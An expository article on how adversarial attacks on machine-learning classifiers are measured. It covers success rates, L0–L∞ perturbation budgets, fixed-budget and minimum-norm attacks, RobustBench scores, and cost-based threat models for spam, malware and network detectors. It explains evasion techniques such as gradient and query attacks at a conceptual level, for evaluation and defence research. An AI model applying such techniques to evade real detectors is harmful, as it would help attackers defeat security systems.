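# Attack success rate and perturbation norms in adversarial machine learning: uses and limits

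## What attack success rate and perturbation norms measure

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Much of the field concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. In a typical case, someone makes small changes to the pixels of a photograph of a laundry detergent bottle. A person still sees the bottle, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes) labels it a cup. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) shows this error in the vision system of a humanoid robot.

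Papers that propose an attack or a defence mostly report two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs on which the attack makes the model fail. The perturbation norm measures how far the attack moved the input from the original. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists the success rate among the usual measures of an attack's effectiveness and the norm among the usual measures of its stealth. Both are needed because an attack can easily achieve a high success rate by replacing the picture with a different one, or a small norm by making a change too small to affect the model's output.

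### Adversarial examples and threat models

The idea is older than deep learning. Between 2004 and 2006, researchers studied how spammers could evade statistical filters by disguising "bad" words and adding "good" ones. Biggio and Roli recount that the attacker targeted the words with the most weight in the filter first, to change few words and keep the message readable. In 2013, Biggio and several colleagues built attacks using a model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output fastest. In parallel, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

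What counts as "wrong" needs some care. Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to an input x, c(x) for the true label, and x′ for the altered input. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three definitions in use:

- the model's label changes, f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- the model mislabels the altered input, f(x′) ≠ c(x′);
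- the model's label for the altered input differs from the true label of the original, f(x′) ≠ c(x).

These definitions are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the change is small. They differ on images the model misclassified before the attack. If such an image keeps its wrong label after the attack, it is an adversarial example under the last definition but not the first. This is one reason success rates from different papers are not always comparable.

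A success rate also depends on assumptions about the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that every defence paper should include a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, they argue, the claim that a defence works is either unfalsifiable or could be contradicted by any experiment.

The attacker's goal may be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the model has to output a label the attacker chose. In malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that the model labels benign. Researchers usually define the attacker's ability by a limit on the size of the change to the input.

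Attackers have one of three broad levels of knowledge about the model. With full access (the "white-box" setting), the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. With query access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides this case into score-based attacks, which use the model's output probabilities, and decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on a target they cannot inspect. This works because models trained separately often make the same mistakes.

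Most authors call both query and transfer attacks "black-box", but Zhang and colleagues call query attacks "gray-box" and use "black-box" only for transfer attacks.

The number of steps an attack needs depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. Carlini and colleagues report that, on standard image datasets, full-access attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while query-based attacks can need more than 100,000. A 30% success rate therefore describes a very different model when the attacks are transferred than when they have full access. A model that resists most transferred images may still be fooled by nearly every attack that uses its own gradients.

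### Four ways to measure a change

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the popular test set CIFAR-10, has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in all. Scale each to lie between 0 and 1. The perturbation δ = x′ − x is then a list of 3,072 differences, and a norm boils that list down to a single size:

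- L0 counts the entries that changed at all.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- L2 is straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) named L0, L2 and L∞ as the three widely used norms and said that none perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. L1 has since come into wide use too. Researchers adopted norms largely because they set an exact limit on the attacker that anyone can check.

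Different kinds of change count as small under different norms. Suppose an attacker shifts each of the image's 3,072 values by 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for colour. The L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any value, is 8/255, or about 0.031. The L2 norm is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. Now suppose the attacker instead turns a single black pixel white. Three values go from 0 to 1, so the L∞ norm is 1 and the L2 norm is √3, or about 1.73. The two changes are almost the same size in L2, but the second is about 32 times as large as the first in L∞.

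The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation norm the attacker is allowed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 as 12 under L1, 0.5 under L2 and 8/255 under L∞.

| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turned white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Customary budget on CIFAR-10 | none given | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

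The uniform shift is just within the L∞ budget, but it is three and a half times too large under L2 and eight times too large under L1. The white pixel is well within the L1 budget, which would allow four such pixels, but far outside the other two. An attacker who shifts every value equally can move each by only about 2.3 steps out of 255 without exceeding the L2 budget. "Within the usual budget" therefore means little unless the norm is specified, because the three customary budgets are separate conventions that do not convert into one another.

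The value of a norm also depends on the units. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale is a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the library *Foolbox* (2017) divides by the range of allowed values to remove this difference. For L0, some authors count pixels and others count entries, so the white pixel counts as either 1 or 3.

L2 also grows with image size, because the same small change to each value adds up over more values. To compare images of different resolutions, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore use the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values. Both changes in the table have a mean squared error of about 0.001.

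A norm and a budget ε define a set of allowed inputs around each original image x. This set, called the norm ball, contains every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Under L2 the ball is round, and under L∞ it is a box that extends ε in each direction along every coordinate. In practice, researchers also exclude inputs with any value below 0 or above 1.

A perturbation budget can be too large to be useful. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an L∞ budget of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

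### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

Attack algorithms fall into two families according to which of the two numbers they hold still. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for any error inside the ball. It does so by maximising the model's loss, a number that rises as the model's prediction gets worse:

maximise loss(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the true label. The standard method is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point in the ball, computes the gradient of the loss, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the edge of the ball if the step went outside. It repeats this tens or hundreds of times. The attack has succeeded if the final image gets a wrong label, and it earns nothing extra for having used less than the full budget.

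A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ y.

A minimum-norm attack produces a distance for each image, while a fixed-budget attack produces a success or a failure. Scionis and colleagues show how closely the two types are related by converting a well-known fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one. Their version starts with a rough estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's label changes. After each success it shrinks the allowed radius towards the smallest successful distance so far, and after each failure it increases the radius.

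No one can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so every attack is a search that may miss adversarial examples. If an attack finds one at distance 0.4, the true minimum is 0.4 or less. An attack that finds none within the budget may have missed one, so a measured success rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability and depends as much on the attack as on the model.

The bound was far off in one early case. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious samples. They attributed this to the classifier's nonlinear form. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. Gradient attacks soon evaded nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used one to show that PDF detectors of this kind were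 vulnerable.

### From single images to a rate

The success rate of a fixed-budget attack is the number of successes divided by a number of images, but it can be difficult to decide which images belong in the denominator. For example, suppose a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images before any attack. The attack makes the model mislabel 450 of those 900, and the 100 images it already mislabeled stay wrong.

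| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Misclassification rate over all images | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |
| ASR over correctly classified images | 450 / 900 | 50% |

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The misclassification rate over all images is its complement, and it counts the model's 100 ordinary mistakes as if they were the attacker's work. The ASR over correctly classified images leaves them out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues choose that version in order to separate the effect of the attack from the errors that the model makes anyway, and they give the identity that ties the numbers together:

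robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

Here that is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Converting one figure into the other requires the clean accuracy.

Published definitions of attack success rate (ASR) still differ in which inputs they divide by. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide by all inputs, so an image the model already misclassified counts as a success at distance zero. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) divides by only the correctly classified inputs. Dong and colleagues use both denominators in one paper, dividing by the correctly classified images for untargeted ASR and by all images for targeted ASR.

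*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) uses "attack success rate" only for targeted attacks and defines "misclassification rate" as the share of predictions that differ before and after the attack. In the example, the misclassification rate would be 45%, provided the predictions for the 100 originally misclassified inputs do not change. Papers can therefore report the same experiment with a rate of 55%, 50% or 45%.

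The choice of measure can determine which of two models looks safer. The defences that Dong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had clean accuracies from 66.3% to 94.1%. Suppose an attack reduced both the least and the most accurate of these models to a robust accuracy of 40%. The attack success rate (ASR) over correctly classified images would then be about 40% for the less accurate model and 57% for the more accurate one. The less accurate model would look harder to attack, mostly because it classified fewer images correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy avoids this distortion, so it is the better single number for comparing models. The ASR over correctly classified images is more useful for judging how well an attack works on images the model would otherwise get right.

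Minimum-norm attacks need a summary other than success rate, because an attack with no limit on its perturbation budget should succeed every time, if only by turning the image into a real member of another class. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting distance for these attacks, with the mean or median as the best single number.

The median minimum distance is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed, so it also depends on which images are counted. In the example, the attack succeeded within ε on half of the 900 correctly classified images, so ε is the median distance over those images. The median over all 1,000 images is lower, because the 100 misclassified images have distance zero and the attack needs to flip only 400 more to reach half.

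An ASR at a fixed budget cannot be compared directly with a median distance. If one paper reports 62% success at 8/255 and another reports a median L∞ distance of 6/255, the reader knows only that the second attack succeeds on at least half of its inputs at 8/255. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) names these incompatible success criteria as one reason it is hard to check claims that a new attack beats the old ones.

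### The security evaluation curve

Both summaries are single points on the same curve. The security evaluation curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. It starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as the attacker gets more room. If d(x) is the smallest successful distance that the attack found for input x, with d(x) = 0 for inputs the model already had wrong, then

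robust accuracy at ε = the share of inputs with d(x) > ε.

A fixed-budget result is the height of the curve at a chosen ε, while the median distance is the ε at which the curve has dropped to 50%. Other success rates can also be fixed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set the rate at 90% and measure the distortion needed to reach it. For one undefended classifier of vegetable seed photographs, the mean squared error needed was about ten times smaller at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64.

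With a minimum-norm attack, the whole curve takes little more computation than a single point. The researcher runs the attack once, sorts the images by distance and counts how many have distances above each budget. With a fixed-budget attack, the researcher must find the smallest budget that works on each image, which takes several runs. Dong and colleagues also plot a curve with the number of steps or queries on the horizontal axis. A defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps is harder to break than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10, though both end with the same robust accuracy.

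Biggio and Roli compare the security evaluation curves of two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on clean data, and the other loses accuracy more slowly as the attack gets stronger. Their curves cross, so the better choice depends on how strong an attack one expects. Robust accuracy at a single ε doesn't show this crossing or what happens just past the chosen budget. A model with 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 might still have 40% at 12/255, or it might have 0%.

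The ranking of real defences can change with the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models under L2 attacks, one trained against L∞ attacks only and the other against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. At the customary budget of 0.5, the L∞-trained model kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, while the other kept 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reversed, and the area under the full curve of accuracy against budget was slightly larger for the model trained against all three. Across the budgets they tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

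The reversal of a twelve-point lead is stronger evidence than that last figure. Five of the twenty models fall between 64.2% and 65.8% at the customary budget, so small differences can move a model several places in the ranking, and some of the budgets are far from any that researchers normally use.

Reporting accuracy at a single perturbation budget also hides faults in the attack. A larger budget can only help an attacker, so the accuracy curve should never rise as the budget grows, and it should reach zero when the budget is large enough. If it levels off at 30%, Carlini and colleagues advise, the attack is not working properly. Measured at only one budget, the same 30% would look like robustness. This check is perhaps the best reason to plot the curve, even when a paper will quote only one number from it.

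The curve depends on the attack that produced it, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Cinà and colleagues base a score for ranking attacks on the area under the curve, but this area averages over small and large budgets, and a given user may care much more about some budgets than others.

Each curve also covers only one norm. When Scionis and colleagues attacked L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack, one model kept 66.5% accuracy at the customary L∞ budget and 64.2% at the L2 budget, but only 9.1% at the L1 budget. A full L∞ curve for that model would not show its weakness to L1 perturbations.

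Researchers disagree about how to evaluate attacks and defences. Some defend a single norm budget and success rate as the common standard, while others would rather measure the resources an attack requires and the harm it does. Still others want to score attacks and defences on many properties at once, or to treat the success rate as a statistical estimate with its own error. This last approach has become more common with language models, where a person or an automated system has to judge whether an attack worked.

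## The case for one norm budget and one success rate

Under the common standard, everyone attacks the same test images within the same norm ball and reports the share on which the attack succeeds. Its defenders argue that a fixed ball turns a vague question, whether a model can withstand an attacker, into one that researchers can answer and check. Few of them think that real attackers keep to an L∞ budget of 8/255.

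### From a surprising result to a training objective

Researchers first used norms to show how surprising a model's mistake was. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change, measured by L2, that would make an image classifier output a label they had chosen. The altered images usually looked identical to the originals to a human viewer. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the field's focus on small perturbations partly to this result.

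In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation based on the L∞ norm. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by

ε × Σ|wᵢ|.

Each shift is tiny, but the total grows with the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the output moves by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method applies it in a single step:

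x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss).

They also gave a reason for limiting the largest change. Image files usually store 256 levels per colour, so a classifier should not react to differences smaller than one level. But their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used a budget of 0.25, or about 64 levels.

Two years later, Carlini and Wagner used norms to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner wrote one attack for each of L0, L2 and L∞, and all three succeeded every time, with or without distillation. The perturbations were close in size to those needed for an undefended network, so distillation had added almost no robustness.

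In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the norm ball part of training itself. They looked for model parameters θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimum trains the model to withstand it. Madry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at similar loss values, which suggested that other gradient attacks would do little better.

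On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported about 46% robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a later public leaderboard of defences, lists the same model at 44.04%. Such a small drop after years of stronger attacks was unusual. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect.

### What a fixed ball makes possible

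Testing a classifier requires correct labels. An attack that takes 100 steps on each of 10,000 test images produces a million altered images, too many to label by hand. If the norm budget is small enough, each altered image still shows the same thing as the original and can keep its label. Carlini and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind the usual definition of an adversarial example. The change can be visible, as long as a person would still give the image the same label. Gilmer and colleagues observe that by 2018 the perturbations in newer papers were usually large enough to see.

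The norm ball also defines the worst case exactly, as the maximum of a known function over a known set. Without a limit on the perturbation, "the input on which the model does worst" has no useful answer. Attackers can use gradients to search for the maximum, and mathematicians can sometimes prove an upper bound on it or a certified radius, which is a distance within which no change to the input can alter the label.

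Proof and attack can give nearly the same estimate of robust accuracy, as one RobustBench entry from 2020 shows. A proof guarantees that this five-layer network correctly classifies at least 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images, whatever the attacker does within the norm ball. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The network's accuracy on unaltered images is low as a result, at only 44.73%.

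With an exact definition, readers can spot a false claim before anyone runs an attack. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini discusses a paper that reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST under an L∞ budget of 0.5. Since that budget lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, the classifier can classify only about one digit in ten correctly. Carlini concludes that any correct evaluation must report 10% or less.

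Agreed limits also settle what counts as breaking a defence. Suppose the defenders claim that their model resists L2 changes of up to 1.5. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack must stay within that limit to count as a break. Fooling the model with small L∞ changes instead would be useful research, because it would show that the defence has limited practical value, but it would not disprove the defenders' claim.

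The same clarity makes automatic grading possible. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems do machine learning research, includes a task on L∞ adversarial training. The AI system may rewrite the loss and the attack used in training, but it can't change the data, the model architectures or the attacks that determine its score.

Worst-case search is also useful when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so ordinary testing could hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Carlini and colleagues argue that a determined search for errors can reveal the difference, and that if a strong attacker can't cause a failure, random variation is unlikely to cause one either.

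### Why failure on small changes matters

Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based threat model "highly limited" and say that it doesn't perfectly match real threats. They still think it useful, because a model that fails against norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. They add that withstanding these perturbations does not imply robustness in those settings.

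An attacker who isn't limited to the norm ball can still use every change inside it, so their best possible success rate can't be lower than that of an attacker who is. For example, if a website accepts uploaded image files, an attacker can set every pixel exactly and isn't limited to changing each one by at most 8/255. If a model's robust accuracy within the ball is 20%, at most 20% of images are safe from this attacker.

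This argument holds only if the real attacker can make every change that the norm ball allows. Someone who puts tape on a road sign cannot control each pixel in a car's camera image. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection and language modelling, attackers may struggle to identify the features a model uses, so they can't adjust them directly. In such cases, "almost certainly" is a judgement about how models behave that experiments could prove wrong.

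The argument is therefore strongest when researchers use the standard to reject weak defences. A low score is a good reason to distrust a model that takes digital images from strangers, but a high score shows only that the attacks tried so far mostly fail under one norm and one budget.

### The norm ball as a toy problem

Gilmer and colleagues say that the norm ball was meant as a toy problem, one that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder cases. In their account, many later papers presented progress on it as progress in security. They call the settings in most of these papers "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern, and they ask for threat models based on what actual attackers want and can do.

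Their criticism does not cover work that studies perturbations for other reasons, such as improving how models handle new data or imitating biological vision. Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the L∞ budget, co-wrote both this critique and the 2019 paper that defends norm-based research as a useful exercise. The two positions are compatible, since a simplified problem can be worth solving without describing any real attacker.

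Much depends on whether solutions to the toy problem help elsewhere, and the evidence is mixed. Croce and colleagues list papers that found uses for norm-robust models in transfer learning (adapting a trained model to a new task), interpretability and resistance to kinds of perturbation not seen in training. But they also ran a small test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An undefended model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three models trained against L∞ attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They add that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. Still, the fog result shows that a model robust within the ball is not necessarily robust to every change that leaves the content recognisable.

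### How 0.3 and 8/255 became conventional

Madry and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, released their trained models and invited others to break them within those limits. These budgets, which did not come from measurements of human vision, became standard because later researchers wanted to compare their results with this baseline.

The MNIST value is large but justifiable. Almost every pixel in an MNIST digit is close to black or white. After a shift of 0.3, the dark pixels are still below about 0.3 and the light ones above about 0.7, so a person can read the digit. A classifier could undo most of the attack by rounding each pixel to black or white, which makes MNIST unusually easy to defend. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate shades, so rounding would destroy much of the picture. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is only about 3% of the pixel range.

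On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, the convention is 4/255. This is half the CIFAR-10 budget per value, but it allows a larger total change because each image has more values. A typical input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and shifting all of them by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1, compared with 1.74 for shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

A budget is hard to change once it is in use, because adversarial training prepares a model for a particular ε. A researcher who preferred 6/255 would have to retrain the earlier defences to compare them fairly. RobustBench records even rounding differences. In its CIFAR-10 table, seven of the 98 defences carry a note that they used 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

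Both conventions were still in use in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses 8/255 as its default and reports AutoAttack results. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses ImageNet classifiers trained and tested at 4/255.

### RobustBench and its current scores

RobustBench applies the one-budget view most fully. Croce and colleagues created it because faulty evaluations often overestimated robustness, which made it hard to tell which ideas worked. They test every submitted model with AutoAttack at a fixed budget and publish the results and many of the models.

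A standard test is fair only if it works on every entry, so Croce and colleagues restrict which models they accept. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation procedure while classifying. In their view, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

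They also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one defence, and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. This rule decided first place on CIFAR-10. With MeanSparse, a 2024 method, added, the model that now leads the table scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%, below the model's 73.71% without MeanSparse.

The table gives the leading scores on RobustBench and in Croce and colleagues' list of available models, as they stood in spring 2026.

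| Test set and budget | Top robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Year of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 2023 |

A shared L∞ budget makes progress on CIFAR-10 visible. An ordinary undefended model has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Madry and colleagues' 2017 model has 44.04% robust accuracy, the best entry in late 2020 had 65.87%, and the leader from 2024 has 73.71%. Progress was fast at first and then slowed. The leader was trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images, yet an attacker can still fool it on about a fifth of the test images it would otherwise get right.

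These are the best scores on the leaderboard, but they may not be the best published. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record under L∞ by 11.4 percentage points, using a much larger model and training set. If the earlier record was the 59.56% that RobustBench lists for a 2023 model, the new one would be about 71%. That result isn't in the ImageNet table, and none of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries dates from after 2024, so the recent lack of new records may partly reflect fewer submissions.

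Which model ranks as most robust depends on which attack is used to score it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls the MeanSparse model the most robust, based on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks it second because it accounts for a stronger attack.

### What the view concedes

A defender of the common standard can accept that it suits some problems badly. Carlini and colleagues say that the right distance measure and budget depend on the task. They suggest that L0 may make more sense than L∞ when every feature is 0 or 1. For malware, the size of the change may not matter at all, because the attacker only needs the program to keep working and avoid detection.

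Robust accuracy also doesn't show how much a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, known as clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 RobustBench models with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the defended models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 under L∞ and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Papers normally report a defended model's clean accuracy, but Bunzel argues that readers can't judge the loss without the undefended model's figure. For a company that rarely faces attackers, about one extra error in every twelve ordinary images could be a worse problem than the attacks.

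Defenders of the standard also have to concede that a single shared ε can give everyone the same misleading ranking, as the reversal that Scionis and colleagues found under L2 shows. They can reply that researchers would not have found the reversal without models and attacks that others could rerun, and that plotting the whole curve keeps the same norm and the same definition of success. This reply works well against a demand for more budgets but less well against the complaint that the norm itself measures the wrong thing.

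Finally, a high score need not mean that a model sees as people do. Carlini and colleagues list progress towards human-level ability as one of three reasons to study robustness, since small perturbations that reduce a classifier to guessing barely affect people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* rejects, in its title, the inference from robustness to human-like perception. The study used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers to generate test images and evaluated 17 other robust models from RobustBench, so these models were among the best by the field's own standard.

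## The case for measuring the attacker's cost and the harm done

Spammers want sales, and malware writers want their code to run on other people's computers. Neither gains anything by keeping a change small in L2 or L∞. They are limited by money, time, access to the target and the risk of being detected and locked out. Many security researchers would therefore rather measure the attacker's cost and the damage done, and consider the size of the change relevant only when it affects one of these.

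### What real attackers are free to change

Gilmer and colleagues ask who moves first, in addition to the usual questions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them.

Their taxonomy sorts the inputs an attacker can supply into five kinds.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
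|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways nobody can detect | No compelling one found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Pirated video |
| Non-suspicious input | Supply anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets past guards and a face scanner |
| Content-constrained input | Supply anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
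| Unconstrained input | Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Norm-ball research is closest to the first row, since it gives the attacker a random test image and allows only a small change. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to stay undetectable in this sense and could not find a convincing one. A subtle change often helps an attacker, but if it fails, they can usually make a bigger one or start from a different image.

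One of their scenarios is a pay-per-view boxing match that someone streams illegally. The platform uses a model to compare uploads with the original broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, and each of these produces a huge perturbation norm. Viewers will notice but won't mind, because they want the attack to work. The pirate fails only if the match becomes unpleasant to watch, so a useful measure would be how much picture quality the pirate has to give up to get past the filter.

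Sometimes a cruder attack makes the subtle one irrelevant. Papers on small perturbations often mention a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

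Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when the norm limit is removed. They attacked Madry and colleagues' MNIST model, which was then the best defence under the usual L∞ budget and which nobody had broken within that budget. When they changed only background pixels, the model's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle needed a median of six queries to find an error. An attacker who only needs the digit to stay readable could beat this model with almost no effort, despite its high L∞ score.

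The simplest attacker in "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. In a separate subsection, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors, arguing that for security the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. His objection also concerns the attacker's effort, since an error they can reproduce at will is much easier to exploit than one they have to find by chance.

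### A norm as a special case of cost

Researchers were scoring attacks by cost well before anyone attacked deep networks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave every possible input x a cost a(x) to the attacker, who then has to solve this problem:

minimise a(x) subject to the classifier labelling x harmless.

This is the minimum-norm attack with cost in place of distance. Lowd and Meek mostly studied linear costs,

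a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|,

where x* is the input the attacker would send if there were no filter and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For a spammer, x* is the email that sells best. Removing the product's name from it would cost more sales than removing most other words, so the name gets a larger aᵢ. If every aᵢ equals 1, the formula is the L1 norm. An L1 norm is therefore a cost function that treats all changes as equally expensive.

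Suppose a filter scores a spam email 3 points above its threshold. Changing feature A lowers the score by 2 points per unit and costs the spammer 4 per unit. Changing feature B lowers it by 1 point per unit and costs 1 per unit. To lower the score by 3 points, the spammer can change A by 1.5 units at a cost of 6, or B by 3 units at a cost of 3. A is the better attack by the L1 norm because the change is smaller, but the spammer would choose B because it costs less.

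Lowd and Meek also proved that, by querying alone, an attacker facing a linear classifier with continuous features can get within any chosen percentage of the lowest possible cost. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker first estimates the classifier's weights, then changes the single feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If features are either present or absent and all cost the same to change, the attacker is guaranteed only to get within twice the lowest possible cost.

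Cost can thus be as exact as distance, if someone knows the aᵢ. The proofs also assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can produce any combination of them. Lowd and Meek call this an idealisation, and it is far from true in some fields.

### Files that must run and records that must look plausible

Changing one byte of a program can stop it from running, while adding a million bytes that it never uses may leave its behaviour unchanged. The L0 norm is 1 for the first change and a million for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order for an attacker who needs working malware. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to a few changes in the features a defender happens to measure. Some malware authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it.

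Many malware detectors work on features computed from a file, such as counts or lists of its contents. An attacker can use gradients to find features that the model would label harmless, but no working program may have those features. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, accepts gradient attacks on such features only if the attacker can make the changes in practice. An attack success rate for malware means little unless it counts only files that evade the detector and still do their damage.

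Network traffic has similar constraints. An attacker who sends more packets also changes the total number of bytes, the duration of the connection and the average packet size. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that such links between features make gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors. Real attackers also can't see these detectors' gradients, and the detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries.

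With tabular data, such as loan applications, a person may check the record as well as the model. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, imagine a bank customer who enters false information to get a loan. A false income is likely to attract attention, but a false number of pets is not. They therefore weight each change δᵢ by vᵢ, the importance that an expert would give to that feature:

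perceptibility = √Σ(vᵢδᵢ)².

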